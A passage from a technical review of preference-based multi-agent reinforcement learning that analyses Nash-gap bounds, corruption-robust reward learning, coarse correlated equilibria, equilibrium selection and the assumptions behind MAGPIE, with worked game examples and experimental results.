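Nash gap of π̂ ≤ 4n × max over i and πᵢ of E[ Σₕ (C_P × transition uncertainty + C_r × reward uncertainty) ],

where agent i plays πᵢ, the others play the equilibrium, and h runs over the steps. Up to logarithmic factors, C_P grows as dH and C_r as √(dH). The printed version lacks the factor n, although the proof adds up the errors of n agents. Uncertainty of this kind typically falls with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes about four times as many recordings.

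The reward term also needs correcting. Labels determine an agent's rewards only up to a constant, so the gap between the highest and lowest plausible rewards of a single joint action can stay above zero however many labels there are. In the two-game example with λ = 1, the reward uncertainty u of (a₁, b₁) never falls below 0.7, but the proof requires it to become arbitrarily small. The counterexample still holds because the labels are the same in both games. For the positive result, the natural solution is to bound differences in return between recordings instead of individual rewards. Comparisons determine these differences, and the Nash gap depends only on them.

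For agents with a shared goal, Mu and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium under the sum of the learned rewards approaches one under the sum of the true rewards as the number of labels grows. They assume that the data cover all states and actions relevant to each agent's role, which is closer to uniform coverage.

### Why the algorithm is impractical

The method of minimizing an estimated gap comes from Cui and Du's *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), in which the program observes rewards. They attach one margin of error to a whole joint policy instead of adding up separate margins for every joint action. When agents randomize, errors about different joint actions partly cancel, so the single margin can be smaller than the sum of the separate ones. For a given degree of coverage, the amount of data needed therefore grows with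 the sum of the agents' numbers of actions instead of their product.

The search for the best joint policy is still very slow. Calculating the estimated gap of one joint policy is easy, but in the worst case the program has to try them all. Five agents with ten actions each in 20 states have 10¹⁰⁰ joint policies, even if none of them randomizes. Cui and Du point out that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is hard even when all the rewards are known. It is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, for which computer scientists know no fast general algorithm.

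The theorem in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* therefore shows what the data make possible, and the researchers use a different program in their experiments. It first fits a neural reward model to the agents' labels and trains a second network to imitate the recorded behavior. The reward model's loss includes the penalty on sudden changes described earlier, with a weight α. The agents then maximize the total over the episode of

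standardized learned rewards, summed over the agents + β log π_b(s, a),

where π_b(s, a) is the probability that the imitating network gives to the joint action. The second term penalizes unfamiliar actions, and the program limits it to between −10 and 1. It takes the place of the confidence sets. The learning algorithm is the value decomposition of Sunehag and colleagues.

### What diverse recordings achieved

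The experiments use four simulated tasks. In Spread, agents must occupy different landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three predators chase a prey with a fixed policy. In Reference, two agents must each reach a target that only the other knows. In Overcooked, two cooks gather ingredients, cook dishes and serve them for 400 steps.

The researchers trained expert teams and saved earlier versions of the agents as rookies. They then recorded four types of team: all experts, all rookies, agents acting at random, and teams in which one rookie joined the experts. The last type stands for unilateral deviations. The total number of recordings was the same in every dataset, but the mixture varied:

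| Dataset | Expert : one rookie : all rookies : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

The scores are average returns, so higher is better. The clearest evidence for unilateral data comes from the second and third rows in Overcooked. Replacing a quarter of the recordings, all from expert teams, with recordings of teams that had one rookie raised the return from 35 to 222. The standard deviations were large, at 55 and 27, but the return rose similarly with a second learning algorithm, MABCQ, from 50 to 215.

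The same replacement made no difference in Reference, where the return fell only when the random teams were removed as well. This suggests a simpler explanation. If all the teams are equally good, comparisons between them are nearly random, and the reward model has little to learn from. In Spread, results barely differed between the datasets, and in Tag the researchers found that a larger share of expert recordings mattered more than diversity.

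These results support collecting varied recordings, but they do not test the theorem. The program adds up the agents' rewards before training and maximizes the total. This removes any conflict of interest between the agents, so the program searches for the best team rather than an equilibrium among agents with different goals. The paper also reports returns instead of Nash gaps, and a team can have a high return even when one agent could gain by changing its policy. Finally, adding a few rookies does not provide full unilateral coverage, which includes everything that one agent could do.

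The labels were also unusually good. A script drew them from the Bradley–Terry model using the true returns, so the model's main assumption held by construction. With the default setting, a recording that was better by one standard deviation won 99.3% of the time. There were also many labels, with ten pairs for every recording, or 384,000 pairs in each task except Overcooked, which had 9,600.

### The effect of smoothing and of the penalty

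Smoothing the learned rewards over time helped in some tasks but not others. With the diversified data, it raised the return from −22.21 to −20.82 in Spread and from −21.86 to −18.89 in Reference, but lowered it from 30.77 to 28.88 in Tag. In Overcooked, the return was 239 with smoothing and 240 without it.

The penalty on unfamiliar actions mattered much more. Raising β from 0 to 10 increased the return from 4 to 29 in Tag and from 0 to 239 in Overcooked. At β = 10, every joint action to which the imitating network gives a probability below about 37% receives the maximum penalty, so the agents have a strong reason to stay with the most common recorded behavior. Imitation may therefore explain part of the success. A score for plain imitation would help show how much, but the paper's result tables don't include one. But imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because the same penalty with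 purely expert recordings led to a return of only 3.36.

The learned rewards in Overcooked were also less accurate than you would expect from the scores. With the diversified data, their mean squared error was 2.04 after the researchers scaled both learned and true rewards to mean 0 and variance 1. On this scale the error equals 2 × (1 − correlation), so the two were practically uncorrelated. The researchers explain that a model may reward cooking a dish instead of serving it. A completed order involves both, so the total for the episode is nearly the same. This is the freedom to move reward between time steps, which evidently did little harm here.

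Adding agents hurt the results more. In Spread with four agents, training on the mixture with unilateral data gave a return of −31 per agent, compared with −51 for agents acting at random. With seven agents, the trained team scored −25.5, slightly worse than the random team's −23.6. The researchers' explanation is that larger groups are generally harder to train, a problem their method does not address.

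### When someone alters the data

All the results so far assume honest labels. When the program's decision depends on individual deviations, a few dishonest labels can change it. Suppose 10,000 pairs compare the equilibrium of the five-agent game with its 45 deviations, about 222 pairs for each. With honest labels, an agent prefers the equilibrium to one of its own deviations in 62% of these pairs, or about 138. Reversing 100 of those 138 labels changes only 1% of the dataset, but the agent now appears to prefer the equilibrium in just 17% of the 222 pairs. The deviation then looks clearly profitable, so the program will reject the true equilibrium.

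*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in linear Markov games with one label per agent. An attacker can inspect the whole dataset and change up to a fraction ε of its entries in any way, including the recordings. This is a much harsher test than the random errors in the experiments of Lin and Kim and their colleagues, because the attacker can concentrate the changes where they matter most.

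Nika and colleagues keep the general plan of estimating rewards and minimizing an estimated Nash gap, but they replace each statistical step with a robust version. For the rewards, they use trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the entries that fit worst. The guarantees are:

| Goal | Coverage | Error due to corruption | Search for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Uniform | of order ε^(1−o(1)) | Tries every joint policy |
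| Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | of order √ε | Tries every joint policy |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | of order √ε | Quasi-polynomial time |

The exponent 1 − o(1) approaches 1 as ε becomes small, so the error is almost proportional to the corrupted share under uniform coverage, and proportional to its square root under unilateral coverage. If we ignore the constants, ε = 1% gives errors of about 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. Each bound also has a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but collecting more data doesn't reduce the error due to corruption if the attacker can alter the same share of it.

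The rates differ because the guarantee from robust regression depends on how the data vary. In general, robust regression keeps the average squared error of its predictions on the uncorrupted data at order ε, so a typical error is of order √ε. If the data vary in every direction, the estimated weights are also within order ε of the true ones. Under unilateral coverage, weights far from the true ones can still predict the recorded comparisons well. Nika and colleagues therefore use gradient steps to search the confidence set for rewards that make the gap large.

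The required gradient cannot be calculated, so it is approximated by the difference in average features between the two policies that produced the recordings. If both recordings in every pair come from the same policy, as in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, this difference is zero apart from estimation error, so it gives no useful direction for the gradient steps.

The guarantee under uniform coverage is weaker than it appears in the table, because the full theorem contains a factor e^H, where H is the length of an episode. For episodes of ten steps, this is about 22,000. Such a factor is plausible for preference data, because the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat when two returns are far apart. The probability that an evaluator prefers the worse recording is close to zero whether its return is lower by 10 or by 11, so a few false labels can greatly change the estimated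 reward.

The uniform condition as stated also cannot hold in a linear Markov game. It requires the comparisons to vary in every direction of the feature space, but the next-state probabilities always add up to one, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and joint action. Over H steps this sum adds up to H in every recording, so the comparisons cannot vary in that direction. Changing an agent's reward parameters in that direction only adds a constant to all its rewards, which affects no decision, so the theorem presumably needs coverage only in the other directions. The unilateral condition avoids the problem because Nika and colleagues state it in terms of differences between recordings.

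### Settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium

The first two algorithms of Nika and colleagues go through every joint policy, so they are as impractical as the algorithm they build on. Better data would not help, since a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute even when the game is known. Nika and colleagues therefore aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead.

In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random draw determines what each agent does, and no agent could gain by committing to its own policy before the draw. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door. If one goes and the other waits, they earn 2 and 1 respectively. If both wait, they earn nothing, and if both go, they crash and lose 10 each. If a coin toss decides who goes first, each robot earns 1.5 on average. If the other robot still followed the coin, a robot that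 always went would earn 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4 on average, and one that always waited would earn 0.5. Neither robot would gain by ignoring the coin, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the coin makes the robots' choices depend on each other.

The new goal is weaker because it only ensures that no agent can gain by deciding, before the draw, to ignore it. Suppose the first robot can also rush through the door, which earns it 3 if the other robot waits and −10 if the other robot goes. Always rushing would earn −3.5 on average, so the coin toss still qualifies. But if the toss assigns the first robot to go, that robot knows the other will wait, and it would rather rush. A coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore most convincing when the agents are bound to follow the draw. The agents also need a common source of randomness while they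 act, such as a list of random numbers they all received in advance.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to calculate than a Nash equilibrium because the agents don't have to choose independently. In a one-step game, its conditions are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, whereas the conditions for a Nash equilibrium involve products of the agents' separate probabilities. Agents can also approach a coarse correlated equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly in simulation, with each agent shifting probability toward the actions that would have given it a better result. Under their average joint behavior, no agent could then gain much by switching to a fixed alternative.

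Nika and colleagues use a fast version of this procedure, called Optimistic Hedge. Working backward from the last step, their program builds a one-step game for each state from the optimistic and pessimistic estimates and runs Optimistic Hedge on it for T rounds. This adds an error of order Hn²/T to the bound but otherwise leaves the √ε guarantee unchanged.

The running time is only quasi-polynomial because it includes a term of order (nd)^log(1/ε), whose exponent grows slowly as ε shrinks. With five agents and 20 features, the term is about 1.6 billion for ε = 1% and about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.01%. Protecting against less corruption therefore takes longer. A user can shorten the calculation by assuming a larger ε than necessary, but this weakens the guarantee.

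Nika and colleagues have not implemented any of the three algorithms, and they leave open whether √ε is the best possible rate under unilateral coverage.

The relaxation matters most when the agents' interests conflict. In a common-reward game with known rewards and finitely many states and actions, the agents can take turns switching to a better policy. Every switch raises the return they all share, so the process ends at a Nash equilibrium, though it may take many steps and the equilibrium may not be the best one.

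## If there are several equilibria, which one does the learned reward select?

The learned reward determines which joint policies are equilibria and how much reward each one gives, but it usually does not select one by itself. A team can end up at a poor equilibrium, depending on where training starts, how the agents explore and how much reward they lose when an attempt at coordination fails. If the team's reward is a sum of rewards learned for individual agents, even the joint policy with the highest learned reward can be the wrong equilibrium.

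Suppose two agents share a reward of 10 if both choose A, 5 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. As in the game with the boxes, a team at the worse equilibrium, (B, B), stays there because neither agent gains by leaving alone. Whether the team gets there in the first place depends on where it starts. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents choose A. The expected reward is

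10pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q).

If both agents follow the gradient of this expression, p changes at a rate of 15q − 5 and q at a rate of 15p − 5. The sum p + q therefore grows if it is above 2/3 and shrinks if it is below, so the team reaches (A, A) from a starting sum above 2/3 and (B, B) from one below. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, 2/9 of teams, or about 22%, reach (B, B) and get half the reward they could have had.

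For the same reason, an early error in the learned reward can keep the team at a worse equilibrium even after the error is corrected. Suppose the reward model at first gives (A, A) a reward of 4 instead of 10. Agents that start by acting at random will find that B works better, and the team will settle on (B, B). Further comparisons may correct the 4 to 10, but an agent that tries A alone still gets 0. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar concern about Nash-Q, which computes an equilibrium for each state. If a state has several equilibria, small estimation errors may change which one Nash-Q chooses.

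### Risk and exploration

In the stag hunt, a classic game about trust, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. With illustrative numbers, each hunter's own reward is:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. The first is payoff-dominant, meaning it is better for everyone. The second is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that its action is the better choice against a partner who picks at random. Against such a partner, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting hares earns 3. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so more than 75% of the time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán,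 2026) includes the tendency of noisy independent learners to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium in its list of points where the analogy between game theory and reinforcement learning fails.

Training both hunters on the sum of their rewards makes hunting the stag less risky. The team's reward is then 8 for the stag, 6 for two hares and 3 if the hunters choose differently, so hunting the stag is the better choice if the partner does so more than 37.5% of the time. When two agents share a reward, each has two actions, and both mismatches give the same reward, the better equilibrium is always the less risky one.

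This no longer holds when there are three actions. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied how the structure of a game and the agents' exploration affect whether they learn the best equilibrium or a worse one. A standard test is the climbing game, which *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prints with these shared rewards:

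| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both agents explore at random, agent 1 earns −6.3 on average with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. For agent 2 the averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore move to C, where the team earns 5. Agent 2 can then raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 can raise it to 7 by doing the same. At (B, B), neither agent can raise the reward further by switching alone. To reach the 11 at (A, A), one agent would have to choose A first, which would lower the team's reward by 37.

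In the penalty game, from the same source, two joint actions earn 10, but the agents lose 100 if each plays its part of a different one. Each agent also has an action that earns 2 if both choose it and never leads to a loss, so it looks best to an agent whose partner is still exploring.

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in a small grid world, where agents were penalized 10 for leaving the best location and a worse location was safer. An algorithm that maximized average reward concentrated on the worse location. The proposed remedy is optimism, in which each agent gives more weight to the good outcomes of an action, assuming its teammates will learn to cooperate. In the climbing game, an agent that remembered only the best result of each action would choose A. With a learned reward, however, optimism also favors any action whose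 reward the model has overestimated.

Another approach accounts for how one agent's changes affect what its teammates learn. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, add a correction for this effect to the usual gradient. If the correction's direction meets a certain condition, the team is more likely to enter the region from which ordinary learning leads to the desired equilibrium. The correction can also move the equilibria, so they phase it out once the team is in that region. In their experiments, which included the stag hunt, teams entered the cooperative region more often with the correction.

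### One evaluator for each agent

The method of Mu and colleagues, MAGPIE, comes with a proof that it leads to a Nash equilibrium, which makes it a good test of what such proofs say about equilibrium selection. Each agent has its own evaluator, and training repeats these steps:

1. The agents act in the environment, and the program stores what happens.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws 300 pairs of short segments for each agent. The agent's evaluator says which segment in each pair is better.
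3. The program fits one reward model r̂ᵢ(s, a) per agent to these labels, using the Bradley–Terry model. Each model takes the joint action as its input, since the value of an agent's contribution can depend on what the others do.
4. It adds up the learned rewards, r̂ = r̂₁ + … + r̂ₙ, and recalculates the rewards of all the stored experience.
5. A standard algorithm, QMIX, trains the policies on r̂.

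QMIX is a form of value decomposition that combines the agents' values with a network instead of adding them up. The team's value can never fall when one agent's value rises.

The theory behind MAGPIE starts from a true team reward r that nobody has written down. Assumption 4 connects it to the evaluators. Write J(π) for the expected true return of a joint policy, and suppose agent i alone switches from πᵢ to πᵢ′. Let σ and σ′ be recordings made before and after the switch. The assumption is that

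evaluator i prefers σ′ to σ if and only if J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) > J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

This is a strong requirement. In the game where only agent 1's work matters, agent 2's evaluator would have to be indifferent between work and rest. The assumption therefore leaves much of the credit assignment to the evaluators.

### Why improvements by one agent lead to an equilibrium

Under Assumption 4, the agents are playing an ordinal potential game. In such a game, when one agent changes its policy, a single function of the joint policy rises if and only if that agent does better by its own standard. Here the function is J, and the standard is the evaluator's preference.

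Theorem 1 uses this to show that individual judgments can lead to a Nash equilibrium in an idealized form of the turn-taking described earlier for common-reward games. Each agent in turn tries every alternative policy and adopts one if its evaluator prefers the result. Each adopted change raises J, so if there are finitely many policies, the process must end at a Nash equilibrium.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the team reaches. In the game with rewards of 10 and 5, a team that starts at (B, B) stops immediately. If agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with B, the result depends on whose turn comes first. If agent 1 moves first, it switches to B and the team earns 5. If agent 2 moves first, it switches to A and the team earns 10.

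The proof also requires a finite number of policies. Agents that may randomize have infinitely many, even when states and actions are finite, so the proof covers only agents that always take the same action in the same situation. Even for these agents, chance in the environment can violate Assumption 4. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky plan, the risky plan looks better in half of all recordings, although it is worse on average. Longer recordings do not solve this, because discounting gives the early steps the most weight, so early luck never averages out.

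Mu and colleagues present the procedure as a conceptual framework and acknowledge it is impractical. They calculate how long the recordings would have to be. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and returns that differ by at least 1, their formula gives 528 steps. The segments in their experiments are 3 to 20 steps long.

### Why the sum can pick the wrong equilibrium

The practical method adds up the agents' rewards, and its theory needs further assumptions to connect this sum to the true team reward. Mu and colleagues assume that each evaluator's choices follow a local reward rᵢ and that the true reward is a smooth function of the local ones, r = F(r₁, …, rₙ). According to their Lemma 1, Assumption 4 holds if F increases whenever any local reward does.

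That conclusion follows only if the other agents' local rewards stay the same, but they can change. Suppose F is the plain sum of the local rewards, which is increasing in every rᵢ. A striker who shoots instead of passing gains 1, but a better-placed teammate loses 3. The striker's evaluator prefers the shot, but the team's reward falls by 2. Assumption 4 is also one of the lemma's conditions, so the lemma cannot independently support it.

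Assumption 7 rules out such cases directly. If agent i alone changes its policy and its evaluator approves, the others' combined loss must be smaller than agent i's gain:

R₋ᵢ(σ′) − R₋ᵢ(σ) > −[Rᵢ(σ′) − Rᵢ(σ)],

where Rᵢ is agent i's total local reward and R₋ᵢ the total for everyone else. Where the assumption fails, an agent's evaluator can approve of behavior that harms its teammates more than it helps the agent.

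By Theorem 2, if the learned rewards match the local ones perfectly, any joint policy that maximizes their sum is a Nash equilibrium under the true reward. If it were not, some agent could raise the true return by changing its policy alone. By Assumption 4 its evaluator would approve, so the agent's local return would rise, and by Assumption 7 the sum would rise too. This is impossible because the joint policy already maximizes the sum.

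The equilibrium need not be the best one. In the following one-step game, the true reward depends on the sum of the local rewards but also on how the worse-off agent is doing:

r = 2.5 × min(r₁, r₂) + 2.5 × (r₁ + r₂) − 12.5

| | r₁ | r₂ | Sum | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose A** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **Both choose B** | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| **They choose differently** | −1 | −1 | −2 | −20 |

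MAGPIE's sum is highest at (B, B), where the team earns 5 instead of 10. All the assumptions hold for agents that don't randomize. The true reward increases with each local reward. An agent that leaves (A, A) or (B, B) alone lowers its own reward, the sum and the true reward, and an agent that ends a mismatch raises all three. (The minimum has a kink where r₁ = r₂, and the theory requires a smooth function, but rounding off the kink changes the numbers only slightly.)

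If the agents do randomize, the example no longer satisfies Assumption 4. When agent 2 chooses A 30% of the time, agent 1's own average reward is higher if it chooses A (0.2) than if it chooses B (−0.3), but the team does better if agent 1 chooses B (−2.5) than if it chooses A (−11). The best joint policy under the sum is still (B, B).

The theorem's assumptions only concern changes by one agent, but moving from (B, B) to (A, A) requires both agents to change. Comparing whole teams could show that (A, A) is better, because an evaluator who judged them by the true reward would prefer it more than 99% of the time, but MAGPIE never collects such comparisons. Combining the agents' rewards differently could also help. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* breaks ties between equilibria in favor of the one whose worst-off agent receives the most, which would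 select (A, A) here. This criterion would be wrong for a task where only the sum of the rewards matters.

MAGPIE does include a safeguard for Assumption 7. It slightly penalizes the reward model when an evaluator prefers the segment with the lower sum of learned rewards, in proportion to the difference. However, Assumption 7 concerns changes by one agent, while segments drawn from stored experience may differ in the actions of all the agents. In the example, agent 1's evaluator correctly prefers (A, A) and agent 2's correctly prefers (B, B). The penalty applies to one of these two labels whichever outcome has the higher sum, so it pushes the sums toward a tie.

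### A noisier evaluator gets less weight

The choice between equilibria also depends on the scale of each agent's learned reward. Scale would not matter if every agent pursued only its own reward, because multiplying agent 2's reward by a positive constant c does not change its best policy against given teammates. The Nash equilibria therefore stay the same. But the sum in the example becomes 3 + 3c for (A, A) and 7c for (B, B), so the team now prefers (A, A) if c is below 0.75.

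An evaluator's error rate affects this scale, because the learned difference between two recordings is the log-odds of the evaluator's choice. Agent 2's reward differs by 4 between the two equilibria, so its evaluator should prefer (B, B) 98% of the time. If that evaluator's random perceptual error is twice as large, the figure drops to 88% and the learned difference drops to 2. Agent 1's evaluator has the usual amount of error, so agent 1's learned reward is still 3 higher for (A, A) than for (B, B). The sum of the two learned rewards is therefore 1 higher for (A, A).

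In this example the noise happens to lead to the better equilibrium. If the true reward were the plain sum, (B, B) would be the best outcome, and the same noise would stop the team from choosing it. An agent's influence on the team's choice therefore depends partly on how consistent its evaluator is, which is unrelated to how much the agent's work matters.

Comparisons from an evaluator that never errs give only the order of the recordings, so the scale of the learned reward depends on the network and how long training lasts. Mu and colleagues used such evaluators in their experiments.

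Their Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to a limited number of labels, but it assumes that all the agents' rewards have the same scale. If every learned reward is within ε_r of α times the true local reward plus a constant, with one α for all agents, then in a Nash equilibrium under the learned sum no agent could gain more than

ε = 2nε_r / (1 − γ)

by changing its policy alone. For three agents, γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, this is 6, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The theorem that is supposed to supply the common α, Theorem 3, allows each agent a different one.

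The gain in Theorem 4 is measured in the sum of the local rewards, not in the true team reward. If Assumptions 4 and 7 hold, an exact equilibrium under the sum is also an equilibrium under the true reward. Even then, an approximate equilibrium under the sum may not be close to an equilibrium under the true reward, because a change that adds little to the sum can add a lot to the true reward. Mu and colleagues state that ε_r shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. Theorem 3 bounds only the *squared* error at that rate, and only on average over the data, so halving the error could take 16 times as many labels instead of four.

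### MAGPIE's experiments

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on three small tasks with simulated particles and on a simulated production line. Two of the particle tasks are Spread and Reference, described earlier. In the third, a speaker that cannot move sees which landmark is the target and has to signal it to a listener. On the production line, one agent each controls the speed of mounting components, assembling phones and testing them. The true team reward at each step is

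0.5 × (phones finished) − (tasks that overflow a buffer) − 0.02 × (energy used).

Individual credit is hard to assign in this task because a stage that works fast can make the next one overflow. Scripts evaluated the agents with rules written for each role. The rule for the first stage rewards that stage's throughput and the line's overall output, and penalizes overflows at that stage and the next. It therefore includes much of the team's objective, which makes Assumptions 4 and 7 more plausible than they would be for an evaluator that looked only at the first stage.

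The main baseline for MAGPIE was QMIX trained on the true reward. Averaged over five training runs, the two methods had similar final returns on all four tasks. In Spread, MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly and ended marginally lower. Segment length hardly affected the results, although longer segments slightly sped up learning on the production line. In Spread with three to six agents, MAGPIE again performed about as well as QMIX.

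MAGPIE also outperformed MAPT and a method with a single reward model for the whole team in the two tasks for which Mu and colleagues show this comparison. But they gave those two methods a random team label whenever the agents' evaluators disagreed, to imitate a person overwhelmed by watching the whole team. This assumes that judging a team is hard, and a person might do considerably better than chance. In another comparison, MAGPIE did about as well as MATD3, an algorithm that received the true reward.

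Removing the safeguard for Assumption 7 made little difference in Spread, apart from slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues explain that their rules already account for the team's objective, so violations are rare. Multiplying the agents' rewards instead of adding them gave much worse results.

These experiments show that labels for individual agents can replace a hand-written reward in small tasks with well-designed rules, but not that MAGPIE finds the best equilibrium. Mu and colleagues treat QMIX with the true reward as an upper bound, but QMIX can itself settle on a worse equilibrium. Because of the way it combines values, the action that looks best to one agent cannot depend on its teammates' current choices. In the game with rewards of 10 and 5, the best action does depend on those choices, so QMIX can only fit an approximation that depends on which joint actions are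 most common in its experience.

An appendix proves that a simplified version of the learning algorithm converges to the best joint policy for the learned reward, assuming that the optimal value function is a sum with one term per agent. In a one-step game, this assumption removes the selection problem, because each agent's best action does not depend on what the others do.

### Shaping the reward without changing the equilibria

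Potential-based shaping moves reward between time steps by adding γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) to agent i's reward when the state changes from s to s′. The potential Φᵢ must be zero at the end of an episode. In the discounted sum over an episode, all the potentials cancel except the first, so the agent's return changes by −Φᵢ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This change is the same whatever the agents do, so it doesn't affect how much an agent gains or loses by switching policy, and the Nash equilibria stay the same.

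Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this result to several agents. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved it independently, allowing the agents' interests to conflict and each agent to have its own potential. They also proved a converse, that any extra reward that depends on s and s′ but does not have this form changes the equilibria in some games.

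Unlike a change of scale, shaping also preserves the ranking of the equilibria, because every joint policy's total changes by the same amount. It can still affect which equilibrium the team learns. Lu and colleagues report from earlier work that, for single agents, shaping has the same effect as starting Q-learning from different initial values. The starting point is one of the factors that determine which equilibrium is learned. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* likewise describes shaping as changing the agents' exploration but not the equilibria.

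For example, suppose two robots must walk to the same site, A or B, before they can earn the 10 or the 5. If the potential is high near site B, each robot gets a bonus for approaching it and loses that bonus at the end. Early in training, the robots have learned about the bonus but not yet about the later loss, so both spend more time near B. Once they regularly meet there, neither gains by going to A alone. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed shaping function can lead to less desirable equilibria in this way, and proposes choosing the extra rewards by solving for the equilibrium that is best for the group.

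Learned rewards can contain such shaping by accident, since comparisons of complete trajectories do not rule it out. Two reward models can therefore fit the labels equally well and have the same equilibria with the same values, yet still lead the same learning algorithm to different equilibria.

### Giving agents different weights

In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, but they use "preference" to mean the weights an agent gives to several objectives, not an evaluator's choice between recordings. In their example, two cars meet at an intersection without traffic lights. If both put speed first, they may crash, and if both put safety first, they may both wait. The team does better if one car gives more weight to speed and the other gives more weight to safety.

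They show the effect exactly in a one-step game. Each of two agents chooses the average of a random number with a variance of 1. The team does best if the averages are ½ and −½. Each agent also receives two guiding rewards, one for being close to 1 and one for being close to −1, and its weights determine how much each counts:

| Agent 1's weights (near 1, near −1) | Agent 2's weights | Equilibrium | Team return |
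|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ¼, −¼ | −1.5625 |
| ¾, ¼ | ¼, ¾ | ½, −½ | −1.5 |
| ¼, ¾ | ¾, ¼ | 0, 0 | −1.75 |

The first row shows the best result the team can get if both agents have the same weights. With different weights that suit their roles, the agents reach the optimum, where the remaining −1.5 comes only from the randomness. Swapping those weights between the agents keeps them just as different but gives the worst result of the three.

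Each set of weights produces a game with a single equilibrium, so changing the weights moves the equilibrium instead of selecting one of several. In this game the agents would reach the optimum by following the team's reward alone, so the right weights solve a problem that the guiding rewards create. Guiding rewards are more useful when the team's reward is rare. In a version of Spread with two agents and two landmarks, agents that learned their own weights succeeded in all test episodes, while a standard algorithm with equal weights succeeded in 80%. Wang and colleagues averaged these results over three training runs.

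## How can an agent free-ride or harm its teammates while the team is still preferred?

A team comparison shows only which recording is better overall, not whether every agent helped, so an evaluator can still prefer a team with a free-riding or harmful member. An agent free-rides if it contributes less than it could and still receives the reward for the team's success. This can happen because its teammates make its work unnecessary or because the learned reward credits the wrong agent. The evaluator may also miss the harm an agent does, or the team may be so far ahead that the harm hardly affects the comparison.

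Three measures of success can come apart in these cases. The evaluator's labels show how often the evaluator prefers the team to another one. The learned team reward is the total that the fitted model predicts. The true team return is what the team actually achieves. When an agent stops contributing or starts to do harm, they change as follows:

| | Evaluator's labels | Learned team reward | True team return |
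|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant effort | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Wrong credit | Worse, if anyone compares the new behavior | Unchanged or higher | Lower |
| Harm outside the evaluator's view | Better, from an evaluator who watches only the harmful agent | Lower, but the agent trains only on its own part | Lower |
| Saturated comparisons | Almost unchanged | Slightly lower, if the model is accurate | Slightly lower |

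### When one agent's work is enough

Suppose the team earns 3 if at least one of two agents works, and 0 if both rest. If both are working and agent 2 stops, the team still earns 3. An evaluator who judges by the result has no preference between the two recordings, and an accurate learned reward gives both the same total. Training therefore doesn't encourage agent 2 to start working again, and even a tiny penalty for working would encourage it to rest.

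Agent 2's idleness may be fine. If work uses energy, the team does better when one agent rests. But idleness is a problem if agent 2 could be useful elsewhere or if the team needs a backup. Suppose each worker fails independently in 10% of episodes. Two workers then succeed 99% of the time and one worker 90%, so the average return drops from 2.97 to 2.7 when agent 2 rests. The preference labels barely reflect this drop, because both teams usually succeed. An evaluator who sees one episode from each team prefers the team with two workers only 54% of the time.

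### When the learned reward credits the wrong agent

Wrong credit is more serious because the true return can collapse while the learned reward stays high. In the earlier game, where only agent 1's work matters, recordings in which both agents work or both rest determine only the sum of their credits, which is 3. The model's split of that sum can then depend on which agent's behavior is easier to detect.

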